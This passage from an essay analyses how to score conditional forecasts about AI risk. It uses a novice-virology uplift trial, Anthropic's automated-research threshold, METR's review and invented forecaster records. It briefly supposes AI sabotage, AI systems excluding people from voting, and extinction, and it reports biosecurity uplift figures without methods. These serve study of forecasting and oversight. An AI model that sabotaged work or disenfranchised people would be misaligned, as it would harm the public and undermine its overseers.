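| Success with the internet only | 12% | 6.6% | – |
| Success with language models | 27% | 5.2% | – |
| Chance of an outbreak in 2028 | 0.3% | – | 0.2% |
| Same, for the 15 best forecasters of the trial | 0.18% | – | 0.10% |

The superforecasters came closest, with medians of 8% and 16% for the two groups in the trial. The virologists expected 30% and 40%. Detailed knowledge of laboratory work did not help them predict how beginners would perform, although 17 virologists are too few to prove much.

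The forecasters also said how they would judge the risk of an outbreak given different results from a repeat of the trial in 2026 with newer models. Their median forecast was 0.3% if 5% of the language-model group succeeded, 0.7% if 25% succeeded while the internet-only group stayed at 5%, and 1.3% if half the language-model group succeeded. An earlier survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza. The conditions are different, but the similarity suggests that the 1.3% was not peculiar to one group of forecasters.

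### Did the forecasters keep their word?

The forecasters had said that more success in the laboratory would mean a higher risk of an outbreak, and most had expected more success than the trial found, so their forecasts of that risk should have fallen. Of the 65 forecasters, 26 lowered their forecast, nine raised it and 30 left it unchanged. If rises and falls were equally likely, a split this lopsided would happen less than 1% of the time.

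The trial may not have caused all of the change. The forecasters also saw each other's predictions before answering again, and their forecasts moved closer together. Seven of the 15 people who had predicted the trial best changed their outbreak forecast, nearly the same proportion as in the whole group, even though they presumably had the least to learn from the trial.

The size of the change is harder to judge. The closest earlier forecast is the 0.3% the group gave for a repeat of the trial in which 5% succeed, and the median after the real trial was 0.2%. The group therefore moved slightly further than its earlier answer implied. But the hypothetical trial used newer models, and failure by a 2026 model would be more reassuring than failure by a 2025 one, because AI would have less time left to improve before 2028.

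A group's medians can also look consistent when individual forecasters did not update as they said they would. For example, one forecaster might have said they would halve their forecast and then left it unchanged, while another said they would keep theirs and then halved it. The medians are also sensitive to who is included. A footnote gives the starting median as 0.3% for the 65 people who returned and 0.2% in a chart of all 77, although the main text gives 0.3% for the full group too. By the footnote's figures, leaving out twelve people moved the median by 0.1 percentage points, as much as the trial did.

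The 30 people who didn't change their forecasts weren't necessarily being stubborn either. The survey's definition of a human-caused outbreak includes laboratory accidents, which might have nothing to do with beginners using AI. The forecasters also expected language models to become more useful, with a median success rate of 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030. Someone who had always thought the 2025 trial was weak evidence about 2028 was right not to change their forecast. To distinguish such people from those who ignored the result, Parry and colleagues would have to compare each person's answers with the forecasts that person had given for that result.

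### "I was almost right"

People who don't change their minds seldom say that they are ignoring the evidence. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that when scholars were asked whether working with an opponent had changed either one's beliefs, about 34% described some change, 24% described none, and 41% gave answers that the researchers classed as "complicated". One scholar said it was the wrong question because scientists' prior beliefs are not relevant to science.

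The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who also worked on the adversarial collaboration, had studied such answers among political experts since the 1980s. His 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment* describes how he asked experts to make what he called reputational bets. Each expert said how confident they were in their own view of a situation, how likely an event was if that view was right, and how likely it was if the main rival view was right. Once the result was known, Tetlock used Bayes's rule to calculate how confident the expert should now be, and compared this with the confidence the expert then reported.

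The rule multiplies the odds on the expert's view by how much better or worse that view predicted what happened. An expert who shares the beliefs in the earlier example of fast and slow AI progress is 50% confident that progress is fast, and puts the chance of a pass at 30% if it is and 10% if it isn't. If no system passes, the new odds on fast progress are

(0.50 ÷ 0.50) × (0.70 ÷ 0.90) = 0.78

so the expert's confidence should fall from 50% to 44%. An expert who changes this little is being reasonable. But one who had put the chance of a pass at 90% if progress was fast should fall to 10%. If that expert reports 45%, they have moved only an eighth of the way.

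Tetlock found that experts who won their bets became more confident, much as the rule required, while those who lost changed their minds far less than they should have. The experts he called foxes, who drew on many ideas, updated their beliefs better than the hedgehogs, who relied on one big idea. Experts also tended to misremember their old forecasts as closer to what had happened, so a scorer needs the original numbers in writing.

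Some forecasters whose predictions failed said that the conditions for their forecast had not been met, while others said that they had nearly been right. Experts who had expected hardliners to keep control of the Soviet Union could point to the coup attempt of August 1991, which might have succeeded with better planning. Those who had predicted the break-up of Canada could point to the 1995 referendum on Quebec's independence, which failed by about one percentage point. They could also say that they were wrong only about the timing.

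Any one of these explanations could be true. Quebec did come close to voting for independence. But the overall pattern is suspicious because experts whose forecasts succeeded seldom volunteered that they had nearly been wrong. If narrow results show how much depends on luck, they should also reduce the confidence of the experts who were right.

The comparison with Bayes's rule has a weakness, because it holds experts to probabilities they gave before they knew how events would unfold. An expert may since have learned something important or realised that the original numbers were careless. But new information should sometimes count against a failed view as well as for it, so it can't easily explain why the experts who were wrong, as a group, changed their views too little.

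### When is the defence fair?

A forecaster who wrote "if a system passes E" can fairly say that the condition was not met. That means q shouldn't be counted as wrong, but the forecaster should still lower P(Y) to 10% and accept a score on r in 2030. The defence is unfair if the forecaster adds the condition only afterwards. Someone who forecast a 50% chance of an incident, with no "if", can't explain its absence by saying that they meant "if companies abandon their safety rules". One test is whether they would have refused credit for the forecast if an incident had happened while the companies kept those rules.

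A forecaster can fairly defend a forecast as "nearly right" if they said in advance what a near miss would mean. On the ladder of scores described earlier, the chance of an incident was 16% if the best system scored between 60% and 79%. If the best score is 79%, the forecaster can therefore say 16% instead of the 10% that applies to a failure in general, but staying at 18% would still be too high. Without the ladder, nobody could tell whether 16% was a considered judgement or an excuse.

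The timing defence is usually weaker than it sounds, because r already includes the possibility of delay. The forecaster's 10% covers every way an incident could happen by the end of 2029 without a pass by the end of 2027, including a pass in 2028 followed by an incident. Someone who now says "it's just a year late" and keeps P(Y) at 18% is saying that their r was too low. They may be right, but the scorer should record the 18% as a new forecast and leave the old r in place.

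Forecasters can honestly use the timing defence if they gave probabilities for several dates. A forecaster who put a pass at 20% by the end of 2027 and 60% by the end of 2028 has lost little when 2027 ends without a pass. One who said 90% by the end of 2027 should expect that result one time in ten. If they then say 90% for 2028 and again for 2029, and no system passes, the chance of three such failures would be one in a thousand if the forecasts were independent. They seldom are, since the same mistaken view of AI progress could lie behind all three, but in that case the forecaster should have given up the view after the first or second failure.

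## How can an indicator that is never allowed to fire be penalised?

"The condition was not met" is a fair defence only if the condition could have been met. If a platform voids untested forecasts, a forecaster risks nothing by giving a 95% chance of disaster conditional on an event that will never be recorded, whatever AI does. This can happen without dishonesty, because some indicators are badly worded and others depend on a test that nobody runs.

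An indicator that is merely unlikely has none of these faults, but it can look the same from outside.

| Indicator | What it might look like for evaluation E | What gives it away |
|---|---|---|
| Merely unlikely | The pass mark is 80% and the best system scores 40% | Nothing: a large enough jump in ability would settle it |
| Vague | "A system does very well on E" | Two people see the same score and disagree |
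| Raised when approached | The pass mark goes up to 90% after a system scores 78% | Dated copies of the question differ |
| Never measured | Nobody pays to run E after 2026 | At the deadline there is neither a pass nor a fail |
| Judged by an interested party | A developer marks its own system, and a pass would delay the release | The judge loses something by saying yes |

All five could leave the same record at the end of 2027, with no pass on E, so counting void forecasts can't separate them. A more useful test is whether the indicator would fire if AI had the ability E is meant to detect. An indicator with a pass mark that is simply high would fire in that case.

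### A threshold judged by the company it binds

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research had several of these faults, but it fired anyway. Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, the company treats the threshold as met if "we determine" either of two things. The first is that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is that AI progress is, or will be, twice as fast as it would be without much help from AI, and twice as fast as the best extended run Anthropic has seen without such help. For the second, automated research must also plausibly explain a substantial part of the increase. If progress normally multiplies effective compute by nine in a year, doubling its speed would multiply it by about 81, which is two years' growth in one.

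Anthropic's own experts assess the risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate. The same two people propose changes to the policy, which the board approves after consulting a trust that helps oversee the company. Both also have a reason to prefer a "no", because after a "yes" any risk report on such a model must have outside review if the report has important redactions.

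The threshold's wording has changed several times. According to its log of revisions (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic split the threshold in two in March 2025, with one level for automating entry-level research and another for dramatic acceleration. By February 2026 the policy referred to compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. In April Anthropic explained that it meant doubling the speed of progress, not the productivity of researchers. It called this a clarification, and it may have been only that, but it ruled out the reading that would have been easier to meet, since doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double the speed of progress. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists another update.

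It was also hard to judge whether a model had crossed the threshold. In February Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the version then in force, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and needed "more subjective" assessments than it would like.

By the summer, assessments differed on whether the threshold had been crossed. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic put the acceleration below a factor of two in its public August report, but called a higher factor plausible in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by 15 July. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one set of private figures, although most of the relevant researchers at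 both organisations leaned towards "not yet". In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on its investigation, concluded from the published evidence that the threshold had already been crossed.

On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company based this on the models it expects to build and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold. Zinner notes that these judgements can both be true, because the earlier one covered only that model, while the announcement was about where the research is heading.

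A forecast might begin "if Anthropic's models cross its research threshold by the end of September 2026". A scorer who relies on the company's announcements would void it, while one who shares Cotra's reading might count the condition as met. A question writer who borrows a company's threshold should therefore quote the exact version and name the person who decides whether it has been crossed.

The case also suggests that judges with a stake in the outcome don't always lean towards "no". A company writing a prospectus may have good reasons to disclose a risk early. Anthropic's definition also lets it act on expectations, so it need not wait for benchmarks that lag behind the research. But outsiders can't check the decision, because Anthropic has not said which future models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects from them. If those models disappoint, the threshold will still have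 been met under Anthropic's definition.

### Scoring p as well as q

One way to discourage indicators that have little chance of occurring is to make forecasters state p, the chance that X occurs, and to score it. The scorer can then score all four combinations of whether X and Y occur together. In *Conditional Markets*, Hanson divides the future this way for a war and a troop movement, and gives the logarithm of the reported probability as an example of a payment that rewards honesty.

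In the running example, the forecaster gives "X and Y" a probability of 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.10. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so if both events happen, the score is

ln 0.10 = ln 0.20 + ln 0.50 = −1.61 − 0.69 = −2.30

If neither happens, it is

ln 0.72 = ln 0.80 + ln 0.90 = −0.22 − 0.11 = −0.33

The log score of the joint forecast always splits like this, into a score for what happened to X and a score for what happened to Y given that:

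log P(X and Y) = log P(X) + log P(Y|X)

If X fails, the same rule applies with "not X" in place of X, and q does not affect the score. Suppose a rival puts the chance of a pass at 0.60, against the original forecaster's 0.20. If 2027 ends without a pass, the rival scores ln 0.40 = −0.92 for p and the original forecaster scores ln 0.80 = −0.22.

The Brier score does not separate p from q as cleanly if the scorer applies it to all four combinations and adds up the squared errors. A forecaster with a p of 0.60 and a q of 0.90 gives 0.54 to "X and Y" and 0.06 to "X without Y". When X fails, these add 0.54² + 0.06² = 0.295 to the penalty. With the same p and a q of 0.50, both would be 0.30 and would add only 0.18. The more confident forecaster therefore does worse, although nothing has happened that bears on q. The rule is still proper, because honest reports do best on average, but a forecaster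 who lost points this way could fairly complain.

A scorer who prefers Brier scores can avoid the problem by scoring p separately, then adding the score for whichever of q and r applies. When X fails, the penalty is 0.36 for a p of 0.60 and 0.04 for a p of 0.20, and q again does not affect the score.

Scoring p makes it expensive to claim that an indicator will probably fire when it won't. It does nothing about people who admit that their indicator is hopeless. Someone who honestly gives X a 1% chance expects a log score of −0.06 for p, while someone who honestly gives it 20% expects −0.50. If forecasters choose their own indicators, the scoring rule therefore favours the hopeless ones. (Dividing the score for q by the chance of X, as some decision markets do, can't help with an indicator whose chance of firing is zero.)

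Admitting that the condition is unlikely is still useful, because a 95% chance of disaster sounds much less urgent when the condition has only a 1% chance of ever applying.

### How much would anyone learn?

A scorer who wants to discourage hopeless indicators directly can weight them by their value of information, which is how far learning whether X occurred is expected to improve the forecast of Y. The news moves the forecast from P(Y) to q or to r, so one measure is the average squared size of that move:

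p(q − P(Y))² + (1 − p)(r − P(Y))² = p(1 − p)(q − r)²

This is also how much the news is expected to improve the forecaster's Brier score for Y. An indicator that can't fire has a p of zero, so its expected improvement is zero, however high its q.

Compare a dramatic indicator with an ordinary one, when the chance of an incident is 10% to begin with:

| | Dramatic | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| p | 0.01 | 0.30 |
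| q | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| r, from the formula for P(Y) | 0.096 | 0.036 |
| Expected squared change | 0.0016 | 0.0096 |
| Share of the original expected Brier score (0.09) | 1.8% | 10.7% |
| Share of incidents that X would precede | 5% | 75% |

The ordinary indicator is six times as informative as the dramatic one. Much of the ordinary indicator's value comes from the case where it doesn't fire, which would cut the forecast by nearly two thirds. In the running example, E has an expected squared change of 0.16 × 0.40² = 0.0256, or 17% of the original expected score, so it is a good indicator even though it will probably not fire.

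The scorer must take the weights from other people's forecasts and fix them before the question opens. If the scorer instead multiplied each Brier penalty by the value of information implied by the forecaster's own numbers, the forecaster could escape the penalty by reporting the same number for q and r, which makes the weight zero.

### An attempt to find better indicators

Choosing indicators for their value of information is slow. In *Conditional Trees*, a Forecasting Research Institute study, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tried to choose them this way for the question of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, defined as a fall in the world's population below 5,000.

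Between May 2022 and October 2023, interviewers spoke with 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. They asked each person for events, typically at three successive dates, that would change that person's estimate of the risk. They offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview led to one of the most valuable questions. A team of writers then turned the suggestions into 75 questions with precise rules for settling them.

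Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each question, estimating p and the risk of extinction if the event happened. The researchers picked a shorter list for a survey that allowed about 20 minutes a question. They could compare 13 of the interview questions with ten popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold.

They measured value of information as the expected gain in log score, divided by the maximum possible gain, which a forecaster would get from learning the final answer. On that scale, the dramatic indicator in the table above is worth 1.6% of the maximum and the ordinary one 15%. The division matters because the superforecasters' average estimate of the extinction risk was only 0.25%, so even learning the answer would improve their expected score only slightly.

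Among questions due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p-value = 0.025). For 2050 to 2070, the ratio was eleven but not statistically significant. Nine of the 13 interview questions were more informative than every popular question.

The highest-scoring question for 2030 asked whether AI systems would exclude many people in some country from ordinary life, for instance by stopping at least 5% of adults from voting in a national election. It scored 3.55% of the maximum. The highest-scoring popular question, at 0.28%, asked whether OpenAI would announce by mid-2027 that it had solved the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence. Questions about AI-made films and language models playing chess scored 0.00%.

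The ninefold ratio is easy to overrate because the popular questions scored almost nothing. The seven interview questions for 2030 averaged only about 1.2% of the maximum themselves. Eight people supplied the ratings, and only seven of them rated most of the popular questions. Much of the top 2030 question's score came from one person's ratings. The researchers had also chosen some of the 13 because the same eight people rated them highly in the quick round, whereas they chose the popular questions mainly for their number of users. McCaslin and colleagues present the ratings as a demonstration of the method and warn against giving them much weight.

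The method seems promising for finding indicators, but the choice of raters matters a great deal. A separate group of experts, who put the extinction risk at 17% on average, gave 14.7% of the maximum value to the question of whether the world would still lack an aligned artificial general intelligence by 2070. The superforecasters gave the same question 0.37%. If those ratings were used as weights, a forecast on that question would count about 40 times as much with the experts' ratings as with the superforecasters'.

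The interviews also show how hopeless indicators can arise in good faith. The interviewers asked for events with at least a 10% chance, but people tended to suggest dramatic, improbable ones. The 10% could also be conditional on an earlier event in the sequence. If three events each have a 10% chance given the one before, the last has a one in a thousand chance of happening. The question writers sometimes loosened conditions to make them more likely to be met, which is the opposite of raising a threshold when AI approaches it.

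All these values reflect what people expected to learn. Nobody yet knows whether they will change their minds as they predicted, and the researchers suggest checking once questions begin to resolve in 2030. Until then, anyone can forecast the extinction question, four of the leading indicators and their conditional pairs through Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024).

### Expiry dates and forfeits

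Neither p nor the value of information can be checked if an indicator never comes due. "If a system ever passes E" has no date on which it fails, so its author can keep it in reserve for ever. It needs an expiry date, a named version of the test, and a rule for the case where nobody runs it. For example:

- X occurs if a named testing group runs version 3 of E and publishes a score of at least 80% by 31 December 2027.
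- X fails if the group has tested the leading systems by then and none has reached 80%.
- Otherwise the indicator expires as "unmeasured".

A scorer could also impose a forfeit, a fixed penalty for any indicator that expires without firing. Like any other fixed score for a failed condition, the forfeit gives forecasters no incentive to misreport q. It also gives them no incentive to misreport p, provided that p is scored separately and the forfeit doesn't depend on the p they state.

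It is tempting to charge more when the forecaster sounded more confident, but this makes the rule improper. Suppose someone believes that X has a chance b, reports f, and receives a Brier score for p plus a forfeit of 0.5 × f if X fails. The best report is then

f = b − 0.25(1 − b)

The ordinary score for p already penalises overconfidence by the right amount, so the extra penalty only encourages forecasters to understate p. With the extra penalty, a forecaster who believes 60% gets the best expected score by reporting 50%, and one who believes 20% gets it by reporting zero.

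Even a fixed forfeit has an unwelcome effect on which indicators people choose. The penalty from a forfeit of 0.25 averages 0.20 when p is 0.20 but only about 0.01 when p is 0.95, so the forfeit is a milder version of automatic blame.

A forfeit makes more sense for an unmeasured indicator, charged to whoever was supposed to run the test. Imagine a developer that published a q of 5%, now privately believes 50%, and expects its next system to pass. If it runs the test and the system passes, its expected Brier score is

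0.50 × 0.95² + 0.50 × 0.05² = 0.45

The developer would do better by not running the test if the forfeit were 0.25. The forfeit has to equal 1, the worst possible Brier score, to remove that incentive. No finite forfeit is enough under the log score, because the worst score is minus infinity.

In practice a company that stands to lose months of sales will not care about a Brier score. Taking precautions whether or not anyone has shown that the threshold was crossed would be more effective, because the company would then gain nothing by staying silent. Anthropic did something like this before it released Claude Opus 4.6. It was finding it harder to rule out that a model had crossed its threshold, so it promised to publish a report on the risk of sabotage for every new frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5.

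That is sensible for safety, but a scorer should not count an untested system as a pass. As with near misses, doing so would change what q means, so the scorer should keep "unmeasured" as a separate result.

### Finding an independent judge

A judge with nothing to lose by saying "yes" would remove the conflict of interest but not the other faults. METR has come closest to that role for Anthropic. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the February 2026 report, found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. For the later assessment, METR saw a private version of the August report and much other unpublished data.

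Anthropic's redactions kept most of the best evidence from the public, but METR was free to share its main conclusions and to disclose whether the redactions affected them. METR also found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even an honest, well-informed judge might be unable to settle a vague question.

An outside opinion does not settle the matter under the policy either, because only the company's own determination counts. The rule on compulsory review is also circular. Anthropic must commission a review of a heavily redacted report if it has already concluded that a model crosses the threshold, which is the conclusion an outsider would want to check. The overseeing trust can ask for a review at other times, and METR's review came before Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, so the loophole seems to have done little harm here. It would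 matter more at a company less willing to let evaluators in.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop with 22 experts to argue for independent evaluation combined with tiered disclosure, in which different readers see different amounts of detail. For an indicator, this could mean that a judge sees everything and publishes a ruling by a fixed date, with "cannot tell" as a permitted answer. The developer could then keep its information confidential without controlling the ruling.

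Forecasters can show how far they trust a judge by giving two probabilities, one that the event happens and one that the judge announces it. Someone who thinks a system has a 25% chance of passing E, and that the developer would admit a pass 80% of the time, should report 25% and 20%. The scorer can test only the 20%, but readers can see from a wide gap between the two numbers that the forecaster considers the judge's silence weak evidence that the event didn't happen.

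### Good alarms rarely sound

Penalising an indicator for never firing might seem unfair when it is meant to warn of rare disasters. A smoke alarm that stays silent for ten years isn't necessarily a bad one, and scoring shouldn't push forecasters towards conditions that are met every month.

Scoring p does not harm an honest alarm, since a forecaster who says 1% loses only 0.01 when nothing happens. Scoring the value of information does not harm it either, if that value is measured as a share of the maximum. Suppose a disaster has a 1% chance, and an alarm with a 1.5% chance of sounding is followed by disaster 60% of the time. The alarm would precede nine disasters in ten, and learning whether it sounded would remove more than half of the expected Brier score, even though it will almost certainly stay silent. The dramatic indicator in the earlier table does badly because 95% of incidents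 would happen without it, not because it is unlikely to fire.

A stronger version of the complaint is that the value of information ignores what people would do with the news. Suppose that an incident would cost $100 million and a $30 million precaution would prevent it. At a 10% risk, the precaution isn't worth buying. If the ordinary indicator fires, the risk rises to 25%, which still isn't enough, so this indicator never changes the decision. If the dramatic one fires, the risk rises to 50%, and the precaution saves an expected $50 million for $30 million. The dramatic indicator has a 1% chance of firing, so it is worth 1% of the $20 million net saving, or $200,000, to this decision maker. The ordinary one is worth nothing, despite being six times as informative. If the precaution cost $20 million, the ordinary indicator would be worth $1.5 million and the dramatic one $300,000.

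A scorer who knows what decision the forecast is for should weight indicators by their value to that decision. Expected squared change is a reasonable substitute when many people will use the forecast for different purposes, but the scorer shouldn't use it to discard an alarm that would trigger an expensive precaution.

An alarm that rarely goes off also needs some evidence that it works. Just as people press the test button on a smoke alarm, an evaluator could give E to a system already known to have the ability in question. If that system fails E, the evaluator has found a fault in the indicator without waiting for a disaster.

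### When the warning prevents its own condition

Suppose a forecaster warns that a pass on E is 60% likely and would be dangerous. Alarmed, a developer cancels the training run that would have produced the passing system. The warning was useful, but it caused X to fail, so the forecaster scores −0.92.

If the forecaster could foresee that the developer might cancel, p should have included that possibility. Suppose there was an even chance that the developer would cancel, and the chance of a pass was 10% if it did and 60% if it didn't. Then p was 0.50 × 0.10 + 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.35, and reporting it would have scored ln 0.65 = −0.43 when no system passed. Stating the 10% and the 60% separately, with a definition of cancelling, is better still. If the developer cancels and no system passes, the forecaster scores ln 0.90 = −0.11 for p. If the developer carries on and still no system passes, the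 score remains ln 0.40 = −0.92, and the forecaster can't claim afterwards that the warning must have worked. This doesn't remove the incentive to misreport either p or q when the forecast itself sways the developer.

A warning can also prevent the outcome after X has occurred. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the conditional-trees study was surprised that experts thought extinction more than twice as likely if AI systems shut people out of ordinary life than if they did not. The reader reasoned that such an event would suggest AI was dangerous but might also frighten governments into acting. The institute replied that only four to six experts had answered each question, and that such an event might not provoke much response. It added that the concerned group in its adversarial collaboration had expected less risk after escalating attacks that killed many people,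 mostly because the attacks might frighten governments into acting.

When the two effects are about equal, the value of information can badly understate an indicator's importance. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10%, and that after X it would be 4% if governments reacted strongly and 34% if they did not. If a strong reaction is 80% likely, q is 0.80 × 0.04 + 0.20 × 0.34 = 0.10. X then appears worthless, although the reaction to it could change the risk more than eightfold. The scorer would need to ask about X and the reaction together. McCaslin and colleagues did something similar when they asked the superforecasters about all 16 combinations of four leading indicators, but they considered the task too laborious for the experts.

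## How should a track record with many unfired conditions be reported?

Even after a scorer removes the indicators that could never fire, many will remain that didn't fire. Readers of a forecaster's record need to know how many of the forecasts were tested, which an average score doesn't show. A ledger records this by giving every conditional forecast one of six statuses, including those that produced no score.

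Nora and Theo are two invented forecasters who have each published twenty conditional forecasts about AI. Nora picks conditions that will probably occur, such as a company releasing a new model within six months, while Theo picks dramatic ones, such as a government halting a training run. For simplicity, Nora always puts p at 80% and q at 70%, Theo always puts p at 20% and q at 80%, and both always put r at 20%.

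| Status | Nora | Theo | What the scorer can score |
|---|---|---|---|
| X fired and Y followed | 11 | 1 | p and q |
| X fired without Y | 5 | 1 | p and q |
| Y without X | 1 | 3 | p and r |
| Neither | 1 | 11 | p and r |
| Pending | 1 | 2 | Nothing yet |
| Uncheckable | 1 | 2 | Nothing |

A forecast is pending while either deadline is still open and the result could change. In these two records, X could still occur for every pending forecast. The running example would also be pending throughout 2028 and 2029 if no system had passed evaluation E and no incident had occurred, although the scorer could already score p. A forecast is uncheckable if nobody ran the test it depends on or nobody can settle what its wording means.

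### Three ways to count the voids

Two of Nora's forecasts are void because their condition failed, and so are fourteen of Theo's. On the conditions that fired, their average Brier scores for q are

Nora: (11 × 0.30² + 5 × 0.70²) ÷ 16 = 0.215

Theo: (1 × 0.20² + 1 × 0.80²) ÷ 2 = 0.34

The next table adds the void forecasts in different ways and leaves out pending and uncheckable ones. The figure after each ± is the standard error, roughly how far chance alone would typically move the average.

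| Each void counts as | Nora | Theo | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (0) | 0.19 ± 0.05 | 0.04 ± 0.04 | Theo |
| Wrong (1) | 0.30 ± 0.07 | 0.92 ± 0.06 | Nora |
| Missing | 0.22 ± 0.05 | 0.34 ± 0.30 | Nora, but it could easily be luck |

The forecasts are the same in every row. Free credit makes Theo look very good, automatic blame makes him look very bad, and both make his score look precise. His standard error falls from 0.30 to 0.04 or 0.06 because the scorer has added fourteen copies of the same made-up number.

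Leaving out the voids avoids inventing scores, but it compares an average of two scores with an average of sixteen. Theo's average would have been 0.04, far better than Nora's, if Y had followed both of his fired conditions, and 0.64 if it had followed neither. Those are the best and worst averages possible for someone who always says 80%, and a 95% confidence interval for his long-run score covers nearly the whole range, from 0.05 to 0.63. Nora's runs from 0.13 to 0.32. Nora's q is about as good as she said it would be, but two scores are too few to judge Theo's.

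Even Nora's interval is too narrow if her forecasts are related. Her sixteen forecasts with fired conditions might depend on only four distinct events, with four forecasts for each. If the forecasts in each group always succeeded or failed together, she would have only four independent results, and her standard error would double to about 0.10. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* explains that the site usually changes a question's weight in a tournament when the question is highly correlated with others. A ledger can at least include a count of its distinct conditions.

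### What belongs beside the average

The average for q should cover only fired conditions, since only those test q. The void rate should appear next to the average, which by itself would hide that 2 of Nora's 20 conditions never fired, compared with 14 of Theo's 20.

A high void rate isn't a fault. Theo gave each condition a 20% chance, so he expected four in five to fail, and fourteen of the sixteen settled so far did. His Brier score for p is 0.115, and Nora's is 0.107. An alarmist with the same ledger and the same q who had given every condition a 60% chance would have the same void rate and average for q as Theo, but a worse score for p, 0.335. Only the score for p distinguishes a forecaster who explores unlikely possibilities from one who keeps predicting that they are about to happen.

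Theo's record also tests r reasonably well. Y happened in three of the fourteen cases where his condition failed, and his 20% forecast scores 0.17 on average. Nora has only two such cases, so her record tests r as poorly as his tests q.

Some scorers set a minimum number of questions. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) compares forecasters with others on the same question, and its analysis of individual forecasters includes only those with at least ten questions in a season. If a similar minimum applied to fired conditions, Theo would have no published score for q, which seems right.

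Metaculus uses a softer rule for its accuracy medals. According to its *Medals FAQ*, it divides a forecaster's total score by the number of questions covered or by 30, whichever is larger, so nobody is likely to win a medal through one lucky guess. Suppose Theo beat other forecasters by 20 points on each of his two fired conditions, and Nora beat them by 5 points on each of her sixteen. Theo would get 40 ÷ 30 = 1.3 and Nora 80 ÷ 30 = 2.7.

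This works because Metaculus uses "peer scores" for these medals, on which zero means average. On the Brier scale, zero means perfect, so a scorer who applied the same rule to Brier scores would divide Theo's total of 0.68 by 30, get 0.02, and count the 28 missing questions as perfect forecasts.

### Compare forecasters on the same questions

Nora and Theo chose different questions, so their records would be hard to compare even if they were long. Someone who believes an event has a 70% chance expects a Brier score of 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.21, so Nora scored almost exactly what she should have expected. Someone who picks only safe questions, and believes each prediction has a 95% chance of being right, expects about 0.05. That person would easily beat Nora without being better at forecasting.

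*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives an example with 50 questions that are coin tosses and 50 about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but has no special knowledge of the coin tosses averages about 0.125. A forecaster who has no special knowledge of the rare events but lowers the coin-toss score from 0.25 to 0.15 averages about 0.10, which is the better score. For AI risk, the rare events may be the ones people care about most.

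The choice of questions can affect scores far more than the choice of forecaster. In *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration*, Jenkins and Cardei (2026) gave seven language models the same 40 questions from Manifold. Differences between questions accounted for about 85% of the variation in Brier scores, and differences between models for 0.5%. In two other question sets, differences between questions accounted for 77% and 61%. Jenkins and Cardei acknowledge that seven models are too few to estimate the models' share precisely, and a group that included some very poor forecasters would show bigger differences between them. Still, the result is a strong reason not to rank people by their average scores on different sets of questions.

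Rescaling the scores doesn't solve the problem. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, considers dividing each score by the score a forecaster could get from the local base rate alone, for instance to compare weather forecasters in wet and dry places. But the division also stretches or shrinks the differences due to skill, and MacKay concludes that there is no fair way to compare scores from different sets of events.

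If Nora and Theo answer the same twenty conditionals, the same conditions fail for both of them, so counting each void as 0, as 1 or as missing changes both records equally and can't change who is ahead. Their scores also depend on the same outcomes, so much of the luck cancels when they are compared. If Nora gives Y 70% and Theo gives it 80%, they score 0.09 and 0.04 when Y happens, and 0.49 and 0.64 when it doesn't. The outcome changes Nora's score by 0.40 and Theo's by 0.60, but it changes the gap between them by only 0.20, from Theo leading by 0.05 to Nora leading by 0.15.

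MacKay gives a limit on the luck that remains. If two forecasters typically differ by δ on N independent shared events, chance moves the difference in their average Brier scores by at most about δ ÷ √N. If one of them is exactly right, that person's expected advantage is δ². For the advantage to be at least twice the luck, N must be 4 ÷ δ²:

- With a gap of 20 points, they need 100 shared conditions that fired.
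- With a gap of 10 points, they need 400.

These are worst cases, for outcomes with a probability near 50%. But if p is 0.20, getting 100 fired conditions takes about 500 shared forecasts, so most comparisons of q will remain uncertain for years.

When forecasters haven't answered the same questions, a scorer can try to adjust for difficulty. ForecastBench, which scores people and AI systems as real questions resolve, does this. According to *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), it estimates each question's difficulty from many forecasters' results, subtracts that from the Brier score and adds back the average difficulty. This adjustment can work for q only where X fired, because a void question has no results from which to estimate difficulty.

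Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* calls the benchmark's comparison of superforecasters with AI "extrapolated, not head-to-head", because the superforecasters answered their questions in mid-2024 and newer systems have answered different ones. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models were above the superforecasters' median on the preliminary leaderboard. By April, after more questions had resolved, only one was. Good Judgment has an interest in the result because it sells superforecasters' work, and AI has improved a great deal since April, but the criticism of the method is still valid. It applies even more strongly to conditional forecasts, because a few newly fired conditions could reorder a whole leaderboard.

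### The forecaster's dilemma

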